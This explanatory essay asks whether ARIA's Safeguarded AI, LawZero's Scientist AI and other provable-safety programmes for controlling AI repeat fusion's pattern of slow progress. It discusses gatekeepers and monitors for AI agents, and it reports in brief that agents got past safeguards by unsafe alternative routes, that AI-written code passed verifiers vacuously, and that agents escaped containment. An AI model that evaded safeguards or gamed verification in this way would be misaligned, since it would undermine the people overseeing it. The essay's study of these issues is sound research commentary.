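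His plan centred on a "gatekeeper". AI models would help experts write a world model and a specification, and people would audit both. Developers would then train a separate AI system for the task, and an AI would search for a proof that this system met the specification. Developers could deploy the system only if a trusted checker accepted the proof.

By the end of the programme, Dalrymple wanted to demonstrate this in at least one narrow area, such as balancing a power grid or managing a supply chain. The new system had to be more effective and more robust than existing operations, and the estimated value of full deployment had to be in the billions of pounds.

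He also hoped that a demonstration would help create a worldwide scientific consensus that people could use the most advanced AI only inside systems with such guarantees. In his simplified model of the competition between AI developers, they could agree to this restriction if it took less than 15 years to make the world safe enough for unrestricted AI, and if the restricted systems delivered more than 5 per cent of unrestricted AI's potential value in the meantime.

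### What ARIA dropped

ARIA dropped the machine-learning strand first. It had set aside £18 million for one non-profit organisation to develop the AI that would write models, find proofs and train verifiable controllers. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, up to five teams would spend the first phase, lasting three and a half months, preparing full proposals. In November 2025 the agency announced that it had cancelled the competition shortly before applications were due to close.

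Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon learn many of the necessary skills without ARIA's help, and that he would probably have rejected all the applicants.

ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications such as power grids, although existing projects could finish. A more worrying reason it gave for this change to *Safeguarded AI* was that ARIA had designed the programme on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which it now considered false. Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

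In May 2026 Ammann published a new thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. She wrote that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had "become less likely" and that the programme would instead focus on making society more resilient.

| | 2024 plan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Route to safety | Early consensus on using powerful AI only through gatekeepers | Software and infrastructure that can withstand attack |
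| Machine learning | £18 million for one organisation | Cancelled, with the money moved to tooling |
| Tooling | A language and platform for models, specifications and proofs | Kept, with a wider scope |
| Applications | Power grids, supply chains, clinical trials and similar systems | Cybersecurity first, physical systems later |

ARIA still pursues mathematical guarantees, but it has changed what they are meant to protect. The gatekeeper it first planned would have limited what a powerful AI system could do. Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall as a first demonstration. It would protect a water plant against attacks by people or AI, but it would not make any AI system safe.

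The new goal is also easier to reach. Software follows rules that people wrote, so a world model of it can consist largely of the permitted inputs and the attacker's assumed abilities. The US defence agency DARPA had already shown that verified software such as the seL4 microkernel could withstand expert attackers. ARIA is betting that AI can make verification cheap enough to use widely.

The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann expects its most important applications to come afterwards, from other people using its tools.

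### What the programme has produced

ARIA has funded 22 theory projects, which together are supposed to produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages in which people and AI systems will write world models, specifications and certificates. One team, at the University of Birmingham, works on supermartingale certificates, a kind of proof about systems that behave randomly. In early 2025 ARIA also offered software developers £14.2 million to build the tools, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025).

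The application projects have mostly done groundwork. The start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply-chain workers and built mathematical models of the processes they described. It is now working with companies to build and test AI tools. In April 2025 the University of Oxford announced a project to give quantitative guarantees for AI that analyses business processes (University of Oxford, 2025). These projects may identify where guarantees would be valuable, but they fall well short of the demonstration that Dalrymple wanted by the end of the programme.

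On the prediction market *Will a gatekeeper proof of concept be at least informally published by mid year 2025?*, traders at one point put the probability at 1 per cent, even though a demonstration on a toy problem would have counted. The market was tiny, however, and ARIA had never promised a result by that date.

The cybersecurity work is newer. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertised awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team for production-grade components, with a deadline of 31 October 2026. The software company Galois is using ARIA money to develop Metron, a set of tests of how well AI can reason formally about realistic code. These tests should make it easier to tell whether the tools are improving, but a high score would not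 show that a specification was right.

### Scientist AI and LawZero

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a co-author of the framework, wants to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that understands the world but has no goals of its own. It would propose theories to explain what it observes, then use them to answer questions, including how likely an action is to cause harm. Developers could use those estimates to block any action by an AI agent that looked too risky.

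The system would consider many theories and weight each by how well it explains the data. Suppose that under one theory, with a 90 per cent weight, an action has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm, and under a rival theory, with a 10 per cent weight, it has a 20 per cent chance. The weighted average is about 2.1 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the less likely theory. A system that kept only the best theory would underestimate the risk about twentyfold. A very cautious system might use the 20 per cent figure.

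There are usually too many theories to calculate these weights exactly, so a neural network has to estimate them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the estimates to approach the correct values as the network grows and trains for longer, and training could continue while the system is in use. But eventual accuracy does not limit the error in the meantime, and they place this kind of assurance at level 6 on their own scale, two levels below what they consider a strong guarantee. The set of theories must also include the correct one. Otherwise, more computing will only lead the system to the best of the wrong theories.

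Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to pursue the idea, with about $30 million from donors. Its first milestone was to show that the method works, starting from openly available AI models. It would then try to persuade governments, donors or AI companies to pay for a much larger version, because Bengio thinks the guard must be at least as intelligent as the agent it watches. Keeping up with the most advanced AI is expensive, and ARIA's approach avoids some of that cost by letting an untrusted AI find the proofs.

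### Can a proof cover the physical world?

The main technical objection is that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world. NASA engineers formally checked software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. They could rule out certain design errors for every permitted input, but could not prove that the rover would land safely, or even that a transistor in its computer would not fail. Self-driving cars don't come with proofs that they will never crash, although such proofs would be worth a lot of money.

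Safety is even harder to prove in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted DNA synthesis machines to operate only with a proof of safety. Proving that a new virus is harmless would require modelling its effects on a human body, which has tens of trillions of cells. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell, and this was among the most advanced work of its kind. Modellers would also need detailed measurements of the body, because they can't work out the state of its cells from the laws of physics alone.

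Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, declined an offer to co-author the 2024 framework. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that the DNA proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He also argued that a world model and a specification only move the problem, since developers still have to convince people that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent that time working out directly what could go wrong.

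Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this objection and gave three replies. A world model can include uncertainty about itself, so a poor model should produce a weak guarantee rather than a false one. An AI system that could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate models are possible. Every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

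The last reply is the most convincing, because people can examine and criticise a written assumption. But it doesn't show that the resulting guarantee will be strong enough to be useful. The reply about dangerous AI is weaker, because an AI system might predict people well using a model that nobody can read. The framework's proponents acknowledge that it may be impossible to model human behaviour both accurately and understandably, and suggest allowing for every behaviour within some range instead. That makes the proof safer, but if a controller has to prepare for everything people might do, hardly any useful action may pass the test.

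Omohundro answers that researchers need only set limits on what a system can do, rather than simulate it exactly. Some proposals on DNA are modest enough for this. For example, a manufacturer might prove that a machine will not make any sequence on a list of known pathogens. That proof would mainly concern the machine and its software, so it wouldn't require a model of the human body, but it also wouldn't protect against a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

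Even setting limits on what a large neural network can output is hard. The simplest method tracks the range of values each number in the calculation could take. If *x* is between 0 and 1, then *x* − *x* is always 0, but this method treats the two *x*s as unrelated, so it can conclude only that the answer is between −1 and 1. Over billions of calculations, such errors can grow until the limits are too wide to be useful. More sophisticated methods track how the numbers are related, but they need much more computing.

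*Provably Safe AI*, by Goldhaber and Omohundro, set out a programme of projects in August 2024. Defending it in the discussion that followed, Omohundro proposed leaving the large network unverified but requiring it to write a simpler program or controller and prove it safe. A network that can't do this, he argued, has "no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". Hatfield-Dodds thinks that ordinary software written this way won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so developers who insist on proofs will lose business to those who don't. Dalrymple tried to allow for this in the original plan by requiring the restricted systems to deliver only slightly more than 5 per cent of unrestricted AI's value, but the plan also depended on an agreement that ARIA no longer expects in time.

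A proof may also fail to describe the machine someone is actually using, which could have hidden changes or manufacturing faults. Ammann accepts that this problem is unsolved and lists it among those the ARIA programme has to address.

### Dated forecasts and a bet on a lock

Forecasts about proof-writing have done well. Goldhaber and Omohundro reported in August 2024 that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with PhDs within about two years, and it now does. Tegmark reported in *Provably Safe AI* (2025) that AI's success rate at verifying programs had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. When AI had to write the code as well as verify it, it succeeded in 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but in only 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. His team is trying to produce a formally verified version of the messaging app Signal.

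Forecasts about using the proofs look worse. Goldhaber and Omohundro described a hopeful scenario in which an openly available model would learn to write verified software in 2025, and the world's software vulnerabilities would "rapidly disappear". In May 2026 Ammann wrote that people's ability to verify software had not kept pace with AI's ability to write it. The earlier scenario underestimated how much work it would take to get from a model that writes proofs well to secure software that people use, though it was not a firm prediction.

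The clearest test involves a much simpler object, a mechanical lock. Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested designing one and proving that nobody could pick it. Hatfield-Dodds predicted that nobody would try, or that the attempt would fail, and called the project a "beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". Goldhaber agreed that it was a good test and bet $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000 that it would succeed.

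Under the terms, Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless there is a formally verified design and at least three physical copies of the lock. The design must be public and allow at least a thousand different keys. If the locks exist by then, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one. Goldhaber wins if the experts make credible attempts and fail.

At those odds, Goldhaber would profit on average only if his chance of winning were above 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. He later told Hatfield-Dodds that his estimate had fallen below 10 per cent, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start in the previous six months and none had. He did not concede, partly because he was unsure how much AI could help.

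The first deadline is now less than four weeks away. If Goldhaber loses because nobody built the lock, that will count against the expectation that better proof-writing AI would quickly lead people to build provably safe physical objects, even small and useful ones. It will provide little evidence about whether such a proof is possible.

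## Do these programmes share fusion's pattern?

The bet on the lock has followed fusion's pattern on a small scale, with fast progress on proofs but little sign of the lock itself. But one small bet is weak evidence about provable-safety and world-model programmes as a whole. Whether they resemble fusion depends on several narrower questions, and evidence on most of those should arrive by about 2030.

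### The case for a resemblance

In this comparison, proofs and verified components correspond to the triple product, which rose almost a millionfold while fusion supplied no electricity. World models and safety specifications correspond to wall materials and tritium, which a power plant also needs but engineers have hardly tested.

Proofs have improved very quickly. Experts needed roughly twenty person-years to verify seL4, a small operating-system kernel (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-QED*). With the help of AI agents, Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified a different small kernel, xv6, in 102 days, including the time to develop their method (2026, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*). The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million.

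World models have no comparable record. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists formal models of an AI system's effects as promising research, but notes that they "remain challenging to construct". Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that AI would help mainly with proofs, and that many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

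Dickson's examples are Mars landers and self-driving cars, so applying the argument to fusion extends it. The extension is natural because Lawrence Lidsky made the same kind of complaint about neutrons in 1983, when the triple product was still rising fast.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who bet against the lock, made a related objection in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. He said that advocates point to narrow, well-understood domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but to powerful general AI when they argue that guarantees are important. Fusion publicity can mislead in the same way when it suggests that power stations will soon follow from a laser shot with a *Q* above 1.

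### The case against

These programmes are very young, and nobody has yet set enough target dates to establish a trend. In the same comment, Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware". Another commenter replied that the framework was less than a year old, that its researchers had promised no major results for 2024, and that ARIA was funding projects that would test it. The charge is harder to dismiss now, but ARIA's programme still has a year to run.

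Some of the inputs to these programmes also arrived early. Fusion planners waited decades for budgets and better superconductors, whereas ARIA cancelled its machine-learning competition because general-purpose AI was improving faster than expected.

Software also has no ten-year construction cycle. A programmer who finds a mistake in a specification can correct it and rerun the proof, whereas ITER's engineers must wait decades to test their first machine. ARIA cited faster feedback as one reason for moving towards information technology.

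This last argument is strong for software but much weaker for power grids and biology, where experiments are slow and mistakes can hurt people. If the programmes succeed only in software, they will have avoided fusion's pattern partly by leaving out the fields where experiments are slow.

### Is proof a necessary condition?

A fusion plant can't work without a high enough triple product, but developers might make an AI system safe enough without a proof, through better training, testing and monitoring. A proof is necessary only for a mathematical guarantee, unless Omohundro is right that any complex system without a proof is very likely to be unsafe. He argues in the discussion of Ammann's reply that powerful AI will find and exploit every weakness.

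A high success rate at verification can mean very little, even when the goal is a guarantee. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) tested a method in which an AI model writes programs in the verification language Dafny. The verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs on one set of simple coding tasks. But 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs didn't state what the result should be, and only 1.9 per cent referred to a separate specification. The verifier had checked other things, such as whether the programs would eventually stop.

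Vempaty and colleagues stress that a missing reference doesn't make a program wrong, and that a useful condition can appear elsewhere in the code. Their own system accepted only programs that referred to a specification, yet 11 to 15 per cent of those still failed hidden tests. The triple product can mislead when a plasma is too cold, but a machine at least needs a plasma to score well on it, whereas a program can pass a verifier even if nothing in it specifies its purpose.

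The best-known measure of progress, AI's success rate at verifying Dafny programs, also needs careful interpretation. Tegmark reported that it rose from 68 to 96 per cent. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the best single model reached about 89 per cent, and the 96 per cent figure counts every task that at least one model solved. The models are given a finished program and its specification, and only have to restore missing hints for the verifier. The improvement is real, but the test doesn't include the work critics consider hardest.

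A guarantee must also leave the system able to do its job, just as a fusion plant must sell affordable electricity. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of AI agents. In one of them, safeguards blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This was one study of customer-service-style tasks, so the figure may not hold elsewhere.

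### Can anyone test the missing part now?

Researchers can test many world models today, which is an advantage over fusion blankets. A team could model a warehouse, publish the range of events the model allows, and record any events that fall outside that range.

Ammann argues that a model doesn't have to be exact as long as it never rules out something that can happen. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Ammann also cites Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, whose designers represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. This was good enough for the robot to beat most people. But Ammann acknowledges that nobody certified how wrong the approximation could be, so the robot is evidence that simple models can be useful but doesn't show that they can support a guarantee.

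Rare disasters are much harder to test for. To be 95 per cent confident that a controller causes serious harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, a team would need about 30,000 independent runs without serious harm. That may be practical in a warehouse, but not for a catastrophe that could happen only once. No one can yet test a model against a future AI system that deliberately looks for gaps in the model.

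*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that safety can't be inferred from predictive accuracy alone, because errors in memory, planning or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions. World models therefore resemble fusion's materials problem more than its blanket problem. Researchers can learn a great deal early and cheaply if they choose to, but a hard part will remain untested until powerful systems are in use.

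### A retreat or a sensible revision?

ARIA changed its main goal from building a gatekeeper for powerful AI to making society better able to withstand attacks. Helion also weakened a goal, but it did so after missing the deadline. ARIA changed course before its deadline and explained why, and secure software was on Ammann's list of applications before the change.

Commenters on Ammann's reply disagreed about whether the new goal still serves the old purpose. One welcomed better software security but said that it was "not really an AI safety agenda". Another answered that a company can't keep a powerful AI system safe if a foreign government can steal it. Both have a point. Better security would reduce some of the danger from AI, but it wouldn't do the gatekeeper's job of limiting what an AI system does for the people who legitimately control it.

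The change looks like a sensible revision so far, but in the 2026 thesis for ARIA, Ammann also plans to keep "regularly recalibrating what counts as the new ambitious frontier". This is reasonable when AI is changing so fast, but it makes failure hard to identify, because a programme can't fall behind goals that it keeps resetting to match what has become possible.

### Is money the limit?

ARIA's £59 million is about half a per cent of what private fusion companies have raised, and LawZero started with less than ARIA. More money would allow more experiments.

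But ARIA's recent decisions suggest that money isn't the programme's main constraint. It chose to cancel the £18 million machine-learning award. In May 2026, Ammann wrote that the tooling work was fully funded and that ARIA still had money to allocate for applications. The lock would also have been cheap by the standards of either field. A shortage of people who can write good models, or of customers who want guarantees, would explain these decisions better than a shortage of money.

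The American fusion programme had too little funding to answer this question. World-model research could answer it, because a decisive experiment would cost millions rather than billions.

### What AI has done to the bottleneck

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, under the usual assumptions of computer science, there are many optimisation problems for which no efficient algorithm can give even a slightly better approximation than the standard method. The proof came with a certificate for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. The next day, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the release's 372 results so far. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years and found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help.

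This is almost exactly what provable-safety programmes need. An untrusted AI found a proof that people couldn't follow, and a trusted checker accepted it. More examples soon followed. In November, Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis with 17.4 million lines of Lean code, as Aaronson (2026) described in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a team of AI agents took 11 days in September to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer could check, and by November the same work took 30 hours.

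Fusion has had no comparable advance, such as a machine that could produce almost any plasma its operators described. In July 2026, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* still gave hand-written proofs as the main reason verified software was rare. By November, Lim and colleagues argued that the bottleneck had moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove.

Mathematicians had already settled what to prove for the Unique Games Conjecture, which has a short, precise statement that specialists had studied for years. A safety guarantee, by contrast, needs a statement about a power grid or a hospital, where the people involved may not agree on what counts as harm.

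The gap is already visible in ordinary software. Lim and colleagues examine OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and the start-up Theorem. An AI agent proved that existing test programs for 123 open-source libraries would never crash, and the project found hundreds of bugs. But each test program uses its library in only one way, so the proof doesn't cover other uses.

They illustrate this with a small library for reading a file in pieces. Its code limits each read to the length of the whole file instead of the part that is left. The test program reads only once, so an agent can correctly prove that the test program never crashes, even though the library is faulty. If another program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte file, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end.

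Similar mistakes have occurred in security software. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI-written code that passed every proof even though it derived its encryption keys in the wrong order. Checks for this kind of error included standard test cases, trials with other software, and people reading the specifications.

AI can also help to write specifications. Ammann expects it to suggest parts of a model and find examples that expose mistakes, while people audit the result. In similar work by Lim and colleagues, AI agents read the code and documentation of 29 libraries and drafted rules for how programs may use them, and the researchers then checked the drafts by hand. Translation from ordinary language is less reliable. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, between 25 and 34 per cent of AI translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. They rate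 the evidence in this field as mostly very weak, however, and newer models may do better.

Dickson predicted that AI would not help much with modelling serious threats until it was superintelligent, which would be too late. This prediction now looks too pessimistic for software, but nobody has yet shown that it is wrong for the physical world.

Suppose a project needs six years for proofs and four for models and specifications. If AI made the proofs a hundred times faster and changed nothing else, the project would take about 4.1 years instead of ten. Further progress on proofs could not bring the total below four years.

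### Observations that would settle these questions

Each of these disputes has an observable consequence by about 2030:

| Question | Evidence for yes | Evidence for no |
|---|---|---|
| Does progress on proofs lead to the payoff? | Verified libraries have far fewer serious security flaws than similar unverified ones | They have about as many |
| Can researchers test world models early? | A physical system runs for a year under a published guarantee, and its operators report every departure from the model | Published tests still cover only simulations and toy problems |
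| Was ARIA's new goal a sensible revision? | Later projects extend the tools to AI that controls physical systems | The work stays in cybersecurity, or funders replace the goal again |
| Is money the main limit? | A programme with several times ARIA's budget meets its own dates | It gets the money and still misses them |
| Has AI removed the bottleneck? | Independent experts rarely find serious errors in AI-written models and specifications of real systems | Proofs are nearly free, but experts still have to write or repair most specifications |

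Some evidence will come sooner. Ammann lists as an open question whether there will be a further call for application projects in 2027. If that call included work on physical systems, it would suggest that ARIA thinks the tools are ready for use beyond software.

### A deadline that fusion doesn't have

If fusion arrives 20 years late, the world loses 20 years of fusion power but can still use the plants afterwards. A safety guarantee may lose most of its value if it arrives after the systems it was meant for.

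Ammann says the framework targets AI systems ranging from those that could greatly help criminals cause large-scale harm to those that could discover and exploit new physical principles through computation alone. Ammann doesn't claim that the framework can contain systems at the top of this range. For example, if AI passed through the range between 2028 and 2035, a method that became ready in 2033 would cover two of the seven years, and one that became ready in 2036 would cover none.

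Better AI models help researchers write proofs, but they also bring forward the time when researchers need the guarantee. In fusion, by contrast, a better magnet brings power closer without changing when people need the electricity. Dalrymple gave shorter AI timelines as a reason for ARIA to seek results sooner. In the programme's thesis, Ammann asks whether the most advanced models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030", because the programme relies on their help.

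The deadline is stricter for some uses than others. Verified software for a water plant would still be valuable in 2040. A late guarantee could also protect people from later AI systems, if people still controlled which systems were deployed. But the original gatekeeper needed to be ready before companies and governments came to depend on powerful AI without one. If they routinely let unverified AI run critical infrastructure by 2030, that deadline will effectively have passed, even if researchers are still making excellent progress.

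### Why fusion gives no ready number

It is tempting to turn fusion's record into a probability. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of an event from its past successes and failures. Suppose a goal has the same unknown chance *p* of success every year, and every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. The probability of *n* failures in a row is then the average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ over all values of *p*, which is 1/(*n* + 1). After *n* failed years, the chance of success within the next *m* years is therefore

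1 − (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) = *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

For fusion, with 70 failed years, the chance of success in the next ten is 10/81, or about 12 per cent. For a programme with two failed years, it is 10/13, or about 77 per cent.

Nearly all of the second figure comes from the starting assumption, so it is not good news for AI safety. The rule gives any new goal a 91 per cent chance of success within ten years, however hard the goal is. In 1955 it would have given Homi Bhabha's 20-year forecast of fusion power a 95 per cent chance of coming true.

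The answer also depends on when the count begins. Two failed years is roughly right if it begins with ARIA's programme. But Omohundro, in the discussion of Ammann's reply, traces formal verification to Alan Turing's 1949 proof about a computer program. Counting 77 failed years from then gives about 11 per cent, slightly worse than fusion. Neither date is obviously right, since Turing wasn't trying to make powerful AI safe, but ARIA's researchers built on earlier work.

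The rule also assumes that the chance of success never changes, but AI's new ability to write proofs should change it. Fusion's history is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating the chance of success.

### An earlier comparison with fusion

The forum post *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion* shows how badly a direct comparison can turn out. It concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, was no closer than commercial fusion and probably much further away. Its argument was that fusion had known physical laws, an agreed design and tens of billions of dollars, while AGI had no agreed theory, no design that most experts expected to work, and projects costing only tens of millions.

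Several people objected. One wrote that AI experts tended to overestimate how long progress would take, whereas fusion experts underestimated it. The post's author replied that people had been too optimistic about thinking machines since Charles Babbage. Another said that the funding gap reflected politics rather than the difficulty of the technology. A third gave the example of the railway Hitler planned, with rails three metres apart. Nobody built it, even though it needed no dramatic new technology, while people did land on the Moon and invent smartphones.

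The post was right to be cautious about fusion. It put the chance of "positive energy" by ITER's 2035 target below 50%, and ITER now plans to start using tritium only in 2039. However, NIF has met the narrow definition of breakeven.

Its forecast about AI has been much less accurate. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that 20 years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have seen AI agents escaping from containment, or AI solving famous mathematical problems, as reasons to panic. He writes that these "wild prophecies have come true". People still disagree about what counts as AGI, but AI has advanced much faster than fusion since the post.

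The post's mistake was to treat an agreed design as strong evidence that a technology was close. Guaranteed safe AI has a clear design too, so the same caution applies. One reply pointed out that uncontrolled fusion has existed for about 70 years, in bombs, and that only controlled fusion is hard. The commenter thought AGI would be more like the bomb, because it would sustain itself once built. If so, the closest counterpart to a fusion power plant is AI that people can reliably control, and rapid progress in AI is poor evidence that such control will arrive soon.
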